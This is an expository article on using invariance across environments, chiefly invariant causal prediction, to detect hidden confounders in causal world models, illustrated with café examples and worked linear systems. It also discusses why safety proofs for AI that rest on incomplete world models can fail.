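# Using invariance across environments to detect hidden variables in causal world models

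## Causal world models, missing variables and data from several environments

A causal world model represents which variables in a system cause which others, so it can be used to predict what happens when an action changes one of them. Economists and epidemiologists have long built such models by hand, and AI systems that plan increasingly rely on learned ones. Any of these models can lack an important variable, yet fit the available data perfectly and go wrong only when someone acts on it. One way to look for a missing variable is to compare data from different environments, such as several hospitals or years. If a relationship that should stay the same differs between them, the model is missing something or has some other error. Over roughly the past decade, statisticians have developed a family of tests based on this idea.

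### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

The usual formal language for a causal world model is the structural causal model. Take a café whose owner puts tables out on the pavement. Three variables describe each day: the warmth W in degrees, the number of outdoor tables T, and the sales S in units of £10. Each counts as a difference from its usual level, so T = 3 means three tables more than usual. Suppose the café works like this:

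W := N₁

T := W + N₂

S := T + 2W + N₃

Each line is a mechanism, the rule that produces one variable from its direct causes. The owner puts out more tables in good weather, so the number of tables depends on warmth. Sales depend on both, with each extra table adding £10 and each extra degree adding £20. The N terms are noise, which covers everything else that affects a variable, such as the owner's mood or a passing coach party. Each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The definition in *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), a thesis on learning causal models, requires the noise terms to be independent of one another, and much of what follows depends on that requirement.

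The sign := means that the right-hand side of the equation determines the left, not the reverse. If the owner adds £30 to the till, sales go up but the number of tables does not change. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) compares the equality sign in such equations to the assignment symbol of a programming language.

An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Setting the number of extra tables to three, whatever the weather, means replacing the second line with T := 3, which is written do(T = 3) in standard notation. Average sales are then 3, or £30 above the usual. Under the original model, average sales on days with three extra tables are £60 above the usual, because those days are on average 1.5 degrees warmer than normal and the warmth accounts for the other £30. The £60 figure is therefore the right forecast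 for someone who observes three extra tables, and the £30 figure is the right one for someone deciding to put them out whatever the weather.

### Why one dataset cannot in general reveal a confounder

If nobody recorded the temperature, it is a hidden variable, one that affects the system but is absent from the data or the model. It is also a hidden confounder, because it causes both the predictor (tables) and the target (sales). Many hidden variables are not confounders. Coach parties, for example, raise sales without influencing the number of tables, so an analyst can treat them as noise and still correctly estimate how much a table adds to sales.

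Causal sufficiency is the assumption that the model leaves out no common cause of its variables. The café model violates this assumption if it omits W. The unexplained parts of tables and sales are then W + N₂ and 2W + N₃, which are correlated because both contain W, so they cannot be treated as independent noise.

An analyst who has only T and S would never see the violation. The following model, with no hidden variable in it, fits the same records:

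T := M₁, where M₁ has variance 2

S := 2T + M₂, where M₂ has variance 3

| | True café, warmth hidden | Rival model, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of T | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of S | 11 | 11 |
| Covariance of T and S | 4 | 4 |
| Average S on days when T happens to be 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Average S when the owner sets T to 3 | 3 | 6 |

Means, variances and covariance completely determine a normal distribution, so the two models give T and S the same joint distribution. More days of records would not distinguish them, however many were added. The models differ only in the last row, which is the one the owner needs.

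This situation is general and depends little on the numbers chosen. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, state that a single dataset offers no way to check for an unobserved confounder unless one adds assumptions; they mention one earlier detection method, which works only for linear models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not fully determine the results of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs an example from m pairs of yes-or-no variables, where the first of each pair influences the second and a hidden common cause influences both. There are 2ᵐ such systems with the same causal diagram and the same observational distribution, and each responds differently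 to intervention. With ten pairs there are 1,024 candidates, and even an analyst who knew exactly where the confounders were could not choose among them from observational data.

The direct remedy is an experiment. If the owner tossed a coin each morning to decide on the tables, the link between tables and warmth would disappear, and the remaining relation between tables and sales would be causal. Randomised drug trials work the same way. But experiments are often unethical, too expensive or impractical, and the analyst then has to rely on whatever variation already exists.

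### The invariance principle

A second café in the same chain has the same mechanism for sales, because its customers respond to tables and warmth as those at the first café do. But its manager pays less attention to the weather, so N₂ has variance 3 instead of 1.

An analyst with all three variables recovers the same rule at both cafés, T + 2W with a leftover variance of 1. An analyst without the temperatures gets a slope of 2 and a leftover variance of 3 at the first café, but 1.5 and 4 at the second. The rival model, in which each table is worth £20 and nothing is hidden, cannot explain these differences, because in that model a manager's habits do not affect how much a table is worth.

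Under the invariance principle, a variable's distribution given all its direct causes does not change when other variables are disturbed. An environment, labelled e, is a group of observations collected under one set of conditions, so the principle means that Pᵉ(Y | direct causes of Y) is the same for every e. Bühlmann (2018) calls the proof trivial in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*. Y's mechanism and the distribution of its noise together determine the conditional distribution, and neither depends on e.

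Deciding whether the conditions hold takes judgement. Bühlmann's version requires that the environment does not act directly on the target or alter the mechanism that links the predictors to it. Ideally the environment should also change the predictors, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, add that invariance may not hold if some direct causes are missing from the predictors. *Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models* (2026) sets a similar requirement for models of systems that move between states over time. It justifies the invariance principle only for the full data-generating model, and likens this to requiring that a structural model include all unmeasured causes.

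Peters and colleagues found the pattern in real data from experiments in which biologists had knocked out genes one at a time. They compared these data with undisturbed samples. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied clearly more in the knockout data, although none of the knockouts had targeted that gene. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two sets of samples. For other pairs of genes in the same experiments, the relation did shift.

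The principle is much older than the tests. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed it under the name "autonomy", a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. In his example, a driver measures how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on pressure on the throttle. The resulting curve can be very accurate, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold after such a change, so they are far more autonomous. Haavelmo also saw that autonomy comes in degrees and is always relative to some class of changes. A fragile relation can persist in the records for years if the changes that would break it do not occur. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) makes the same point about the modern version of the principle, noting that a model may be invariant under some changes and fail under others.

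Haavelmo reasoned that causal relations imply invariance across environments. According to Bühlmann, no one considered inferring causes from invariance until Peters and colleagues did so with invariant causal prediction, which searches for sets of predictors whose relation to the target stays stable across environments. A failure of invariance can point to a hidden variable. If the target's distribution given its listed causes differs between environments, either the list is incomplete or the mechanism itself changed.

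This ambiguity is a real weakness, because the slope would also fall from 2 to 1.5 if nothing were hidden and customers at the second café simply cared less about sitting outside. A coach stop opening next door would also shift the distribution of sales, and coach parties are a hidden variable but not a confounder. All of these are called mechanism shifts, meaning changes in a mechanism between two environments, whether real or only apparent because a cause is hidden.

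The absence of a shift is also weak evidence when the environments hardly differ. Two cafés with identical weather and managers would show the same slope of 2, so comparing them would not reveal that temperature is missing from the data. Peters and colleagues note that in the extreme case of identical environments and normally distributed data, every subset of the predictors satisfies the invariance condition, including the wrong ones.

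### Safety proofs that rest on a world model

This is particularly relevant to one programme in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI should supply quantitative guarantees of safety, much as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must meet strict certification standards. The proposed design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does not.

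The risk comes from the last five words. Suppose an AI system manages the café and must never adopt a plan that loses money on average. It proposes adding three tables every day and hiring a waiter for them at £45 a day. The rival model predicts that the plan will bring in £60 a day, so the plan passes the check. At the actual café, it brings in £30 and loses £15 a day. Every step of the proof is sound, but the proof doesn't account for warmth because the model has no variable for it. The logic would be identical if the tables were a drug dose and the sales were a patient's survival.

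Dalrymple and colleagues are aware of this dependence, and their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, with a cautious margin where feasible. They also want the model to represent its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a policy proved safe over n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. The calculation is correct, but it needs a value for ε. The café example shows that past fit is a poor source for that value, because the rival model fits the records without error but is wrong by a factor of two on the first intervention.

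Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They argue that every route to safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply for assumptions that someone has written down, but it helps less with a variable that nobody thought of, because an auditor can't see it in the model and question it. For systems that deal with human users, the economy or ecosystems, they also expect that people may be unable to write accurate models by hand. Machine learning would then have to produce the models, which would lack whatever was missing from their training data.

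Recent work relies even more on these assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government-funded programme in this area, Ammann expects AI agents to do much of the work of proof, and notes that trust then rests mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must audit. The programme's possible applications include power grids and clinical trials, where unrecorded common causes are easy to imagine. Ammann also plans run-time monitoring, which checks incoming observations against the model while the system is in use.

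Researchers working on autonomous vehicles and robots have reached a similar position. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse. Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, therefore build machine-verifiable world models on structural causal models. This makes the causal claims explicit, though a structural causal model can still omit a confounder. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) accordingly treats safety conclusions as conditional on assumptions about dynamics and operating conditions, and proposes that the system defer or abstain when current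 evidence does not support them.

The second café suggests that we can sometimes detect the gap from data before anyone acts on the model, if the environments differ in the right way. But a test of invariance covers only the environments in the data, which Bühlmann separates from the much larger set where people will want to use the result. This separation is harder to ignore when an AI agent uses the model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that the use of powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, and an agent chooses its actions partly because the model predicts something good from them. Even if a model has passed every test on past environments, it is still unclear whether that result holds for what the agent does next.

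## Choosing environments and knowing which hidden variables they can reveal

Comparing the two cafés revealed the missing temperature variable only because their managers responded differently to the weather. An analyst therefore has to decide how to divide the data into environments before running any test, and should work out which hidden variables that division could reveal. Some stay undetectable no matter how many observations there are, even when they strongly affect the target.

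### Dividing the data

Most divisions follow time, place or experimental condition. Bühlmann's examples are ten countries and economic records cut into blocks of consecutive periods. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, divided United Nations data by continent to find out which of nine candidate predictors, such as infant mortality and GDP per head, influence a country's fertility rate. They require that the environment be neither a direct cause of the target nor one of its effects. A country's fertility doesn't determine its continent, but the continent may affect fertility in ways the nine predictors don't capture, since attitudes to family size also vary by region and are hard to measure. Heinze-Deml and colleagues accept that the choice is debatable and mention time as an alternative.

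They also describe how Adrian Raftery and others used timing to compare two explanations of falling fertility in Iran. One attributed the fall to economic growth, which took off in 1955, and the other to the spread of new ideas, which mostly came in 1967 or later. Fertility was already falling measurably in 1959, so the spread of new ideas doesn't explain the early decline.

The division into environments must not depend on the target, on anything the target affects, or on the hidden variables. Peters and colleagues state this condition for systems with hidden confounders. To see why the division must not depend on the target, suppose the café owner has recorded everything, including the temperature, and sorts the days into those with above-average and below-average sales. Among days with the usual warmth and the usual number of tables, sales average about £8 above normal in one group and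 £8 below it in the other. The model is complete, so the difference comes entirely from the sorting. Sorting by the day's tips would cause a similar problem, because tips depend on sales.

*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) gives a medical example. Doctors usually examine patients before choosing a treatment. If the environments are treatments and the model includes the examination results, the patients' condition has influenced which environment they are in. The paper's framework for combining datasets also optionally assumes that the environment and the system share no hidden cause. One experiment on human immune cells met this assumption by stirring the cells and drawing them into batches at random before adding a chemical to each batch. But batches can also differ in who handled them or the time of day they were handled, so a difference between two batches need not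 come from the chemical. The data alone usually can't show whether the division into environments is independent of an unrecorded variable, so the analyst has to justify assuming independence by explaining how the groups were formed.

Splitting the data on a predictor is legitimate but cannot reveal that predictor's confounder. Suppose the owner of the first café has no temperature records and separates days with many tables from days with few. Average sales rise by £20 per extra table in both groups, because the number of tables determines the group, so knowing the group adds no information. Peters and colleagues expect a split to work better when the splitting variable is not a cause of the target. A variable whose value was fixed before the target's is a safe choice.

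Sometimes the boundaries between environments are unknown. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) warn that finding the environments first, by clustering or looking for change points, can void the statistical guarantee or weaken the test. Bühlmann later argues that the guarantee still holds if the grouping uses only variables that the target does not affect. For time-ordered data, Pfister and colleagues avoid the problem by testing directly for changes over many stretches of time.

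The analyst does not need to know what changed between environments. An environment can be a planned experiment, an intervention at some unknown point in the system, or ordinary observation under new circumstances, as long as the change does not alter the target's own mechanism. In the yeast experiments, Bühlmann puts all 1,479 samples with a deleted gene into one environment and the 160 undisturbed samples into another, because each deletion was sampled only once.

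Merging groups like this gives more precise estimates but averages away some of the differences between them. In the extreme case, merging café branches so that both groups held the same mix would again produce two identical environments, which reveal nothing. Peters and colleagues suggest either choosing the grouping in advance or trying several and using a stricter significance level to allow for the extra tests.

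Environments can also differ too much. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, points out that invariance is meaningful only where the environments overlap. If one café has between two and five tables and another has between 20 and 30, comparing them requires an assumption about the shape of the curve between those ranges. Strong shifts can also make the tests unreliable. In Patel's simulations, one established test wrongly rejected the true set of causes in at least 97 per cent of runs, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

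### Three example systems

The three systems below have a known hidden variable, which helps show what a division of the data into environments can reveal. E marks the environment and equals +1 for half the observations and −1 for the rest. X is the recorded predictor, Y is the target and H is the hidden variable. Each N is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and so is H in the first two systems. One extra unit of X always adds one unit to Y.

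System 1: X := E + H + N₁ and Y := X + 2H + N₂

System 2: X := E + N₁ and Y := X + 2H + N₂

System 3: H := E + N₀, X := H + N₁ and Y := X + 2H + N₂

In the café example, X is the number of extra tables, Y is sales and E separates two groups of branches. In System 1, H is warmth, which is much the same everywhere. Managers in one group put out one more table than the weather warrants, and managers in the other put out one fewer. In System 2, H stands for the coach parties. In System 3, H is warmth again and all the managers have the same habits, but one group of branches is in a warmer town.

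The analyst can calculate two slopes. The within-environment slope comes from regressing Y on X while E stays fixed, and equals the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The between-environment slope is the difference in average Y between environments divided by the difference in average X.

When E is fixed in System 1, X varies through H and N₁, so its variance is 2. Its covariance with H is 1. Its covariance with Y is its variance plus twice its covariance with H, or 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the slope within environments is 4/2 = 2. Between environments, average X rises from −1 to +1 while average H stays at 0, so average Y also rises from −1 to +1 and the slope is 1.

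In System 2, X is unrelated to H. With E fixed, the variance of X and its covariance with Y are both 1, so the slope is 1. The averages also give a slope of 1.

In System 3, X and H vary within each environment as they do in System 1, so the slope within environments is again 2. But average H now rises from −1 to +1 together with average X. Average Y therefore rises from −3 to +3, and the slope between environments is 3.

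| | Slope within environments | Slope between environments | Line when E = +1 | Line when E = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1: confounder stays the same | 2 | 1 | Y = 2X − 1 | Y = 2X + 1 |
| System 2: hidden cause unrelated to X | 1 | 1 | Y = X | Y = X |
| System 3: environment moves the confounder | 2 | 3 | Y = 2X + 1 | Y = 2X − 1 |

Systems 1 and 3 both reveal the hidden variable. The line's height changes between environments, but its slope is 2 in each, so an analyst who compared only the slopes would see no difference. At the usual number of tables, predicted sales in the two groups of branches differ by 2 units, or £20.

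The slope can also vary with the environment, as it did between the two cafés in the previous section. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for this in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*. With the numbers of System 1, the slope within an environment is 1 + 2/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the noise in X. A variance of 1 gives a slope of 2, matching the attentive manager's café, and a variance of 3 gives a slope of 1.5, matching the inattentive manager's café.

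The invariance test does not flag System 2, although the hidden variable H is the strongest influence on the target Y. H accounts for 4 of the 7 units of variance in Y, and X accounts for 2. The estimated effect of X on Y is still correct, so omitting H matters only if something later changes H.

### Why some hidden variables show up and others do not

In all three systems each slope consists of the true effect, which is 1, plus a bias that comes from H:

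slope within = 1 + 2 × Cov(X, H | E) / Var(X | E)

slope between = 1 + 2 × (difference in average H) / (difference in average X)

The two biases are 1 and 0 in System 1, both 0 in System 2, and 1 and 2 in System 3. If the slopes differ and the target's mechanism is the same everywhere, at least one bias is nonzero.

Equal slopes are less informative, because the biases might be equal without being zero. Suppose that managers in the warm town of System 3 also put out one table more than the weather suggests, and managers in the cool town one fewer, so that X := E + H + N₁. Average X is then −2 in the cool town and +2 in the warm town, and average Y is −4 and +4. The fitted line is Y = 2X in both environments, with a slope double the true effect, so no test of invariance can find H. This happens only if the biases match exactly, which researchers usually rule out by assuming faithfulness, meaning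 that separate causal influences do not cancel out perfectly. In a small sample, however, a test can miss H even if the biases only nearly match.

The slope between environments equals the true effect in System 1, but treating it as the true effect after an alarm can mislead. In System 3 the slope is 3, which is further from the truth than the ordinary regression estimate. The records can't show whether the slope is the true effect, because the data of System 3 could equally come from a café where each table really adds £30 and a steady hidden variable raises the number of tables while lowering sales.

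Weak invariance helps to describe the difference. It holds when subtracting the predictors' effect from the target leaves a remainder with the same distribution in every environment, even if that remainder is correlated with the predictors. System 1 satisfies this because subtracting the true effect leaves Y − X = 2H + N₂, which is correlated with X but has the same distribution in both environments. In System 3, Y − X averages +2 in one environment and −2 in the other, so weak invariance fails. Subtracting 3X instead leaves N₂ − 2N₁, which has a constant distribution, so an analyst who looked for a coefficient that restores weak invariance would choose 3 rather than the true value of 1.

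Borriero and colleagues work out which hidden causes of a target preserve which kind of invariance, assuming that no environment acts directly on the hidden variables. A hidden mediator, which lies between a predictor and the target, preserves full invariance. Suppose extra tables (X) attract passers-by (H), who buy coffee (Y), and nobody counts the passers-by. With X := E + N₁, H := X + N₀ and Y := H + N₂, the analyst sees Y = X plus noise of variance 2 in both environments. A model that treats tables as a direct cause of sales is good enough to predict what happens when the owner changes the number of tables. A hidden confounder breaks full invariance but preserves weak invariance.

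Peters and colleagues have a similar result for hidden causes that are not confounders. Invariance still holds if no environment acts on those causes or on anything upstream of them, and if no causal path or common cause links them to the recorded causes. In that result, hidden variables with no direct effect on the target do not break invariance, even if the environments act on them.

| Hidden variable | Example | Does the relation between X and Y shift? | Weak invariance at the true effect? |
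|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of Y that changes between environments | System 3 | Yes | No |
| Confounder that stays the same while X moves | System 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Cause of Y that stays the same and is unrelated to X | System 2 | No | Yes |
| Mediator between X and Y, with no direct change to it | Passers-by | No | Yes |

Comparing environments can therefore reveal the hidden variables in the top two rows, barring exact coincidences, but not those in the bottom two. An analyst who tests only weak invariance at the true effect would also miss the steady confounder.

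Borriero and colleagues checked the theory on simulated systems with two targets and eight recorded predictors. When the hidden variables included mediators but no confounders of the predictors' effects, a test of full invariance identified the right predictors in 92 per cent of 50 runs. After they added two hidden confounders, the same test succeeded in only 18 per cent, while a test of weak invariance succeeded in 92 per cent. Real data seldom include instruments that everyone accepts, but the simulation supplied one for each confounded predictor for use in the weak test. An instrument is a variable that influences the predictor, affects the target only through it and is independent of the confounder.

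In their real-data example, Borriero and colleagues use measurements of 11 proteins and other signalling molecules in immune cells. Some cells were undisturbed and others were treated with a chemical that acts on PKC, one of the 11 molecules. For a pair of target molecules, the full test selected Jnk, PKC and Akt as the causes. When the researchers treated Jnk as unmeasured, PKC and Akt no longer gave an invariant relation, but weak invariance did hold once four other molecules were used as instruments. The comparison therefore detected the variable they had removed. But the evidence that Jnk belonged in the model came partly from the same test on the same data, so this is more an illustration than an independent check.

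### How much variety identifies every direct cause

With several candidate predictors, the environments also have to show which ones belong in the target's mechanism. Several sets of predictors may look invariant, and Peters and colleagues trust only the variables common to all of them. More varied environments rule out more of the wrong sets. Their Theorem 2 gives three designs that leave exactly the direct causes, for linear systems with normal noise and no hidden variables:

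- For every variable except the target, some environment fixes that variable alone at a value other than its usual average.
- For every variable except the target, some environment changes the noise of that variable alone, by shifting it or changing its variance.
- A single second environment disturbs the noise of all these variables at once, each by its own random amount.

The third design is the closest to ordinary data, where many things tend to change at once from one place or period to another. But it still requires the disturbances to be independent of one another, and the differences between two towns may well be correlated.

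The first design needs its condition on the fixed value because the method can otherwise miss real causes. Peters and colleagues describe a system in which X₂ raises Y directly but also lowers X₃, which itself raises Y, so that the two effects of X₂ on Y cancel. If one environment fixes X₂ at its average and another fixes X₃ at its average, Y has the same distribution in both as in the undisturbed data. Y then looks invariant without any predictors, so the method finds no causes.

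Theorem 3 shows that one environment can be enough. A direct cause of the target is the youngest if it influences none of the other direct causes. If all the others directly influence the youngest, then an environment that intervenes on it alone identifies every direct cause, even if the analyst doesn't know which variable was changed. The result assumes that the coefficients do not take special values that cancel, as they did in the example above. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) gives a more general condition. The method finds all the direct causes if, for each one, the environment directly affects either that cause or one of its direct effects. Changing an effect of the target only rules out that effect as a cause, and changing a variable unconnected to the rest doesn't help.

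Patel separates two requirements that people often combine under the phrase "sufficiently diverse environments". The environments must disturb the target's causes enough that leaving one out breaks the invariance, and they must disturb its effects enough that wrongly including one breaks it too. If both hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no effect of the target. Either requirement can fail without the other. When Patel's simulations stopped satisfying the requirement on causes, the overlap between the selected and the true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03 (1 is perfect). The method then returned almost nothing, which is safer than returning the wrong variables. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, warn that several newer methods, which estimate a single invariant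 model, may include variables that are not causes when the environments are too alike.

Stronger assumptions reduce the number of environments needed. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two environments besides the original one are enough to recover the whole causal diagram, even in nonlinear systems. The proof requires a one-to-one correspondence between the noise terms and the observed variables. A hidden confounder would generally break this correspondence by adding a source of noise with no matching observed variable.

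Peters and colleagues have one identification result that holds even with hidden confounders. If the second environment adds independent random variation to all the predictors and changes nothing else, only the true coefficients satisfy weak invariance. The two cafés meet these conditions. Any coefficient other than 1 would leave some of the second manager's extra variation in the remainder, so the remainder's variance would differ between the cafés.

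All of these designs act on recorded variables. In System 2, the owner could vary the tables in every way the theorems require and correctly identify them as a cause of sales, but the results would still not reveal the coach parties. That would require an environment that changes how often the coaches come.

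## Searching for predictors whose relation to the target stays stable

The slopes in the last section came from exact formulas for a single predictor. Real data have sampling error and usually several candidate predictors, and nobody knows in advance which of them cause the target. Invariant causal prediction handles both problems by trying every set of predictors and keeping those whose relation to the target could be the same in all environments. Peters and colleagues designed the method to find causes, but an analyst who suspects a missing variable would look for the case where it keeps no set.

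### The procedure

Take a set S of predictors. The method tests the hypothesis that S explains the target in the same way everywhere:

H₀(S): Yᵉ = μ + γXᵉ + εᵉ for every environment e

Here μ is a constant and γ holds one coefficient per predictor, with zero for every predictor outside S. Neither has a label e, because the same values must work in every environment. The noise εᵉ must have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the predictors in S. The predictors themselves may vary in any way. The analyst then takes four steps:

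1. For each set S, including the empty set, regress the target on the predictors in S.
2. Test H₀(S) at a chosen significance level α, such as 0.05, by checking whether the residuals (the parts of the target that the regression leaves unexplained) behave alike in all environments.
3. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
4. Report the intersection, meaning the predictors that appear in all the surviving sets.

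Peters and colleagues offer two tests for the second step. The first fits the regression on all environments but one, predicts the target in the remaining one, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would allow. The second, faster test fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments.

In an artificial example with three candidate predictors, X₂ and X₃ caused the target and X₄ did not. The test rejected every set except {X₂, X₃} and {X₂, X₃, X₄}, so the method correctly reported X₂ and X₃. Regressing the target on X₄ alone gave similar slopes in both environments, and the test rejected {X₄} only because the residuals varied more in one of them.

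The method also gives a range for each coefficient by joining the confidence intervals from all the surviving sets. Peters and colleagues applied it to records of 4,739 American pupils to study what influences whether someone obtains a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils at the median distance from the nearest four-year college, which was ten miles. Of 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 survived, and the empty set did not. Only two variables had a 90 per cent interval that excluded zero. A high score on an achievement test raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a degree lowered it. The distance to a college came before the degree, so the target did not influence the split. But families who value education may choose to live near a college, which would link the split to an unrecorded variable.

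### The guarantee

Let S* be the true set of direct causes, and suppose that H₀(S*) holds. The test then rejects S* with probability at most α. Whenever S* survives, it is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection cannot contain a variable that one of its members lacks. Writing Ŝ for the reported set, this gives

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test keeps S*) ≥ 1 − α

The proof needs no correction for the number of tests, although ten predictors require 1,024 of them, because only wrongly rejecting S* can break the guarantee. Accepting a wrong set by accident can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. For the ranges of the coefficients, the guarantee is 1 − 2α, since the interval computed from S* may also miss the true value.

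The proven guarantee would hold even for a procedure that always reported an empty set, so it does not ensure that the method will find anything. The proof assumes H₀(S*), which generally fails if a hidden confounder links the causes to the target.

The same reasoning limits false alarms. If S* satisfies the hypothesis, the method must reject S* to reject every set, which happens with probability at most α. An analyst can therefore use the rejection of every set as a separate test with the usual error rate. This assumes that the underlying test keeps to its stated level, but Patel's simulations showed that strong shifts can push its error rate far above that level.

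### When the method reports nothing

An empty answer can arise in two ways, and they mean very different things.

Sometimes the surviving sets have no variable in common. If {X₁} and {X₂} both pass, for instance, either could be the full list of causes, so the analyst can't conclude that either variable is a cause. The same happens whenever the empty set passes, which means the target's own distribution shows no detectable difference between environments. In these cases the analyst learns nothing about what causes the target or whether a variable is missing.

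At other times no set survives. Then no linear model built from the recorded predictors is stable across the environments, which is evidence that the model is wrong. A hidden confounder is one of several possible explanations, which a later section compares. Peters and colleagues treat this outcome as a harmless loss of power, since reporting no causes means reporting no false ones. For detecting hidden variables, however, it is the main result, so any report of an empty answer should state how many sets survived.

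The example systems produce both kinds of outcome. In System 1, a steady confounder H affects both X and Y. When the two environments are pooled, X has a variance of 3 and a covariance with Y of 5, so the fitted slope is 5/3. In the environment with E = +1, X and Y both average 1, so the residuals average 1 − 5/3 = −2/3. In the other environment, they average +2/3. With 100 observations in each, this gap is a little over five standard errors, so the test rejects {X}. It also rejects the empty set, because the average of Y differs by 2 between the environments. Since the test rejects every set, it correctly indicates a hidden variable.

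With only 20 observations per environment, the difference in average Y would be less than two standard errors. The empty set would then usually pass the invariance test, and the analyst could draw no conclusion, even though the system is the same.

System 3, where the environment shifts the confounder, looks much like System 1. The pooled slope is 7/3, the residuals average +2/3 in one environment and −2/3 in the other, and the method rejects every set. In System 2, where the hidden cause is unrelated to X, the pooled slope is 1 and the residuals have mean 0 and variance 5 in both environments. The method rejects the empty set, keeps {X} and correctly reports X as a cause but, as expected, does not detect H.

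Recording more variables can make a justified alarm disappear. Suppose that in System 1 the two groups of branches differ in how many tables they own, Z, and that managers put tables out according to stock and weather:

Z := E + N₀, X := Z + H + N₁ and Y := X + 2H + N₂

If the analyst records Z, the environment carries no further information about sales. Both {Z} and {Z, X} pass the invariance test, and the method reports Z. Owning more tables does raise sales, though only indirectly. But the regression on both predictors is Y = 2X − Z, which credits each table put out with twice its true effect, and the analyst has no sign of H. Peters and colleagues prove that in such cases, barring exact cancellations and up to the usual error rate, the reported variables are at least indirect causes of the target. This result helps with listing causes but not with estimating the size of their effects.

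Peters and colleagues also describe a more tolerant version for cases where the target's own mechanism may have changed in a few environments. The analyst chooses a maximum number of exceptions, and a set survives if it passes in all the remaining environments. With ten hospitals and one allowed exception, a set needs to pass in some group of nine. This prevents one unusual hospital from causing every set to be rejected, but the test would also miss a hidden variable that shifted in only one hospital.

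### A version that allows hidden confounders

The ordinary hypothesis fails when there is a hidden confounder, because it requires the noise to be independent of the predictors. Peters and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, weak invariance, which a set S satisfies if some coefficients γ, zero outside S, give Y − γX the same distribution in every environment. The other steps and the proof stay the same. If the environment is independent of the hidden variables, the true coefficients satisfy weak invariance, so S* passes the test with probability at least 1 − α.

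This version works in some situations where two-stage least squares, the standard way to use an instrument, does not. A single environment variable with two values can be enough for several predictors. The method can also work when the environment changes the spread of the predictors but not their averages, and when the target influences some of the predictors in return. If the environment hardly affects the predictors, the confidence intervals become wide, whereas a weak instrument can magnify bias in two-stage least squares.

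| | Pooled slope | Does {X} pass the ordinary test? | Slope that passes the weak test | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 5/3 | No | 1 | 1 |
| System 2 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| System 3 | 7/3 | No | 3 | 1 |

The previous section showed that weak invariance picks out the wrong slope in System 3. The guarantee does not apply there because the environment acts on H. In such cases, the weak test can also misidentify the causes. Suppose X has no effect on Y in System 3, so that Y := 2H + N₂. Subtracting 2X from Y leaves N₂ − 2N₁, which has the same distribution in both environments. The weak test therefore accepts a slope of 2 and identifies X as a cause of Y, although changing X would not affect Y. Before relying on the weak test, an analyst needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the environments did not act on the hidden variables.

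It is also hard to compute. Ordinary regression finds the coefficients for the standard test, but under confounding it finds the wrong ones, so Peters and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values. With ten predictors and 20 values for each, the grid has about ten trillion points. Borriero and colleagues use instruments to pin down the coefficients, which is how their weak test reached the 92 per cent success rate described earlier. At the last step, they choose the surviving set with the best score on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra predictors, whereas the original procedure intersects the surviving sets. Their choice produces a complete model, but the short proof above covers only the intersection.

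### Evidence from simulations and yeast genes

Peters and colleagues tested the ordinary version on 100 kinds of simulated linear system, with 1,000 datasets from each. Every dataset had one undisturbed environment and one in which the noise of some variables had changed. The method's rate of false selections stayed at or below 0.05, the proven limit. Every rival method had a rate of 0.4 or more in some settings.

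LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causation from noise that is not normally distributed, was best at finding the exact set of causes in 54 of the 100 settings, against 23 for invariant causal prediction. A method that searches over causal diagrams and is told which variables the experimenter disturbed was best in 14. Invariant causal prediction guarantees a limit on the chance of naming a false cause, but as a result it often names only some of the causes or none. The other methods have no such guarantee, and their high rates of this error show the risk of reading their output as if they did. Every variable in these systems was available to the methods, so the simulations support the guarantee but don't measure how well invariant causal prediction detects a hidden variable.

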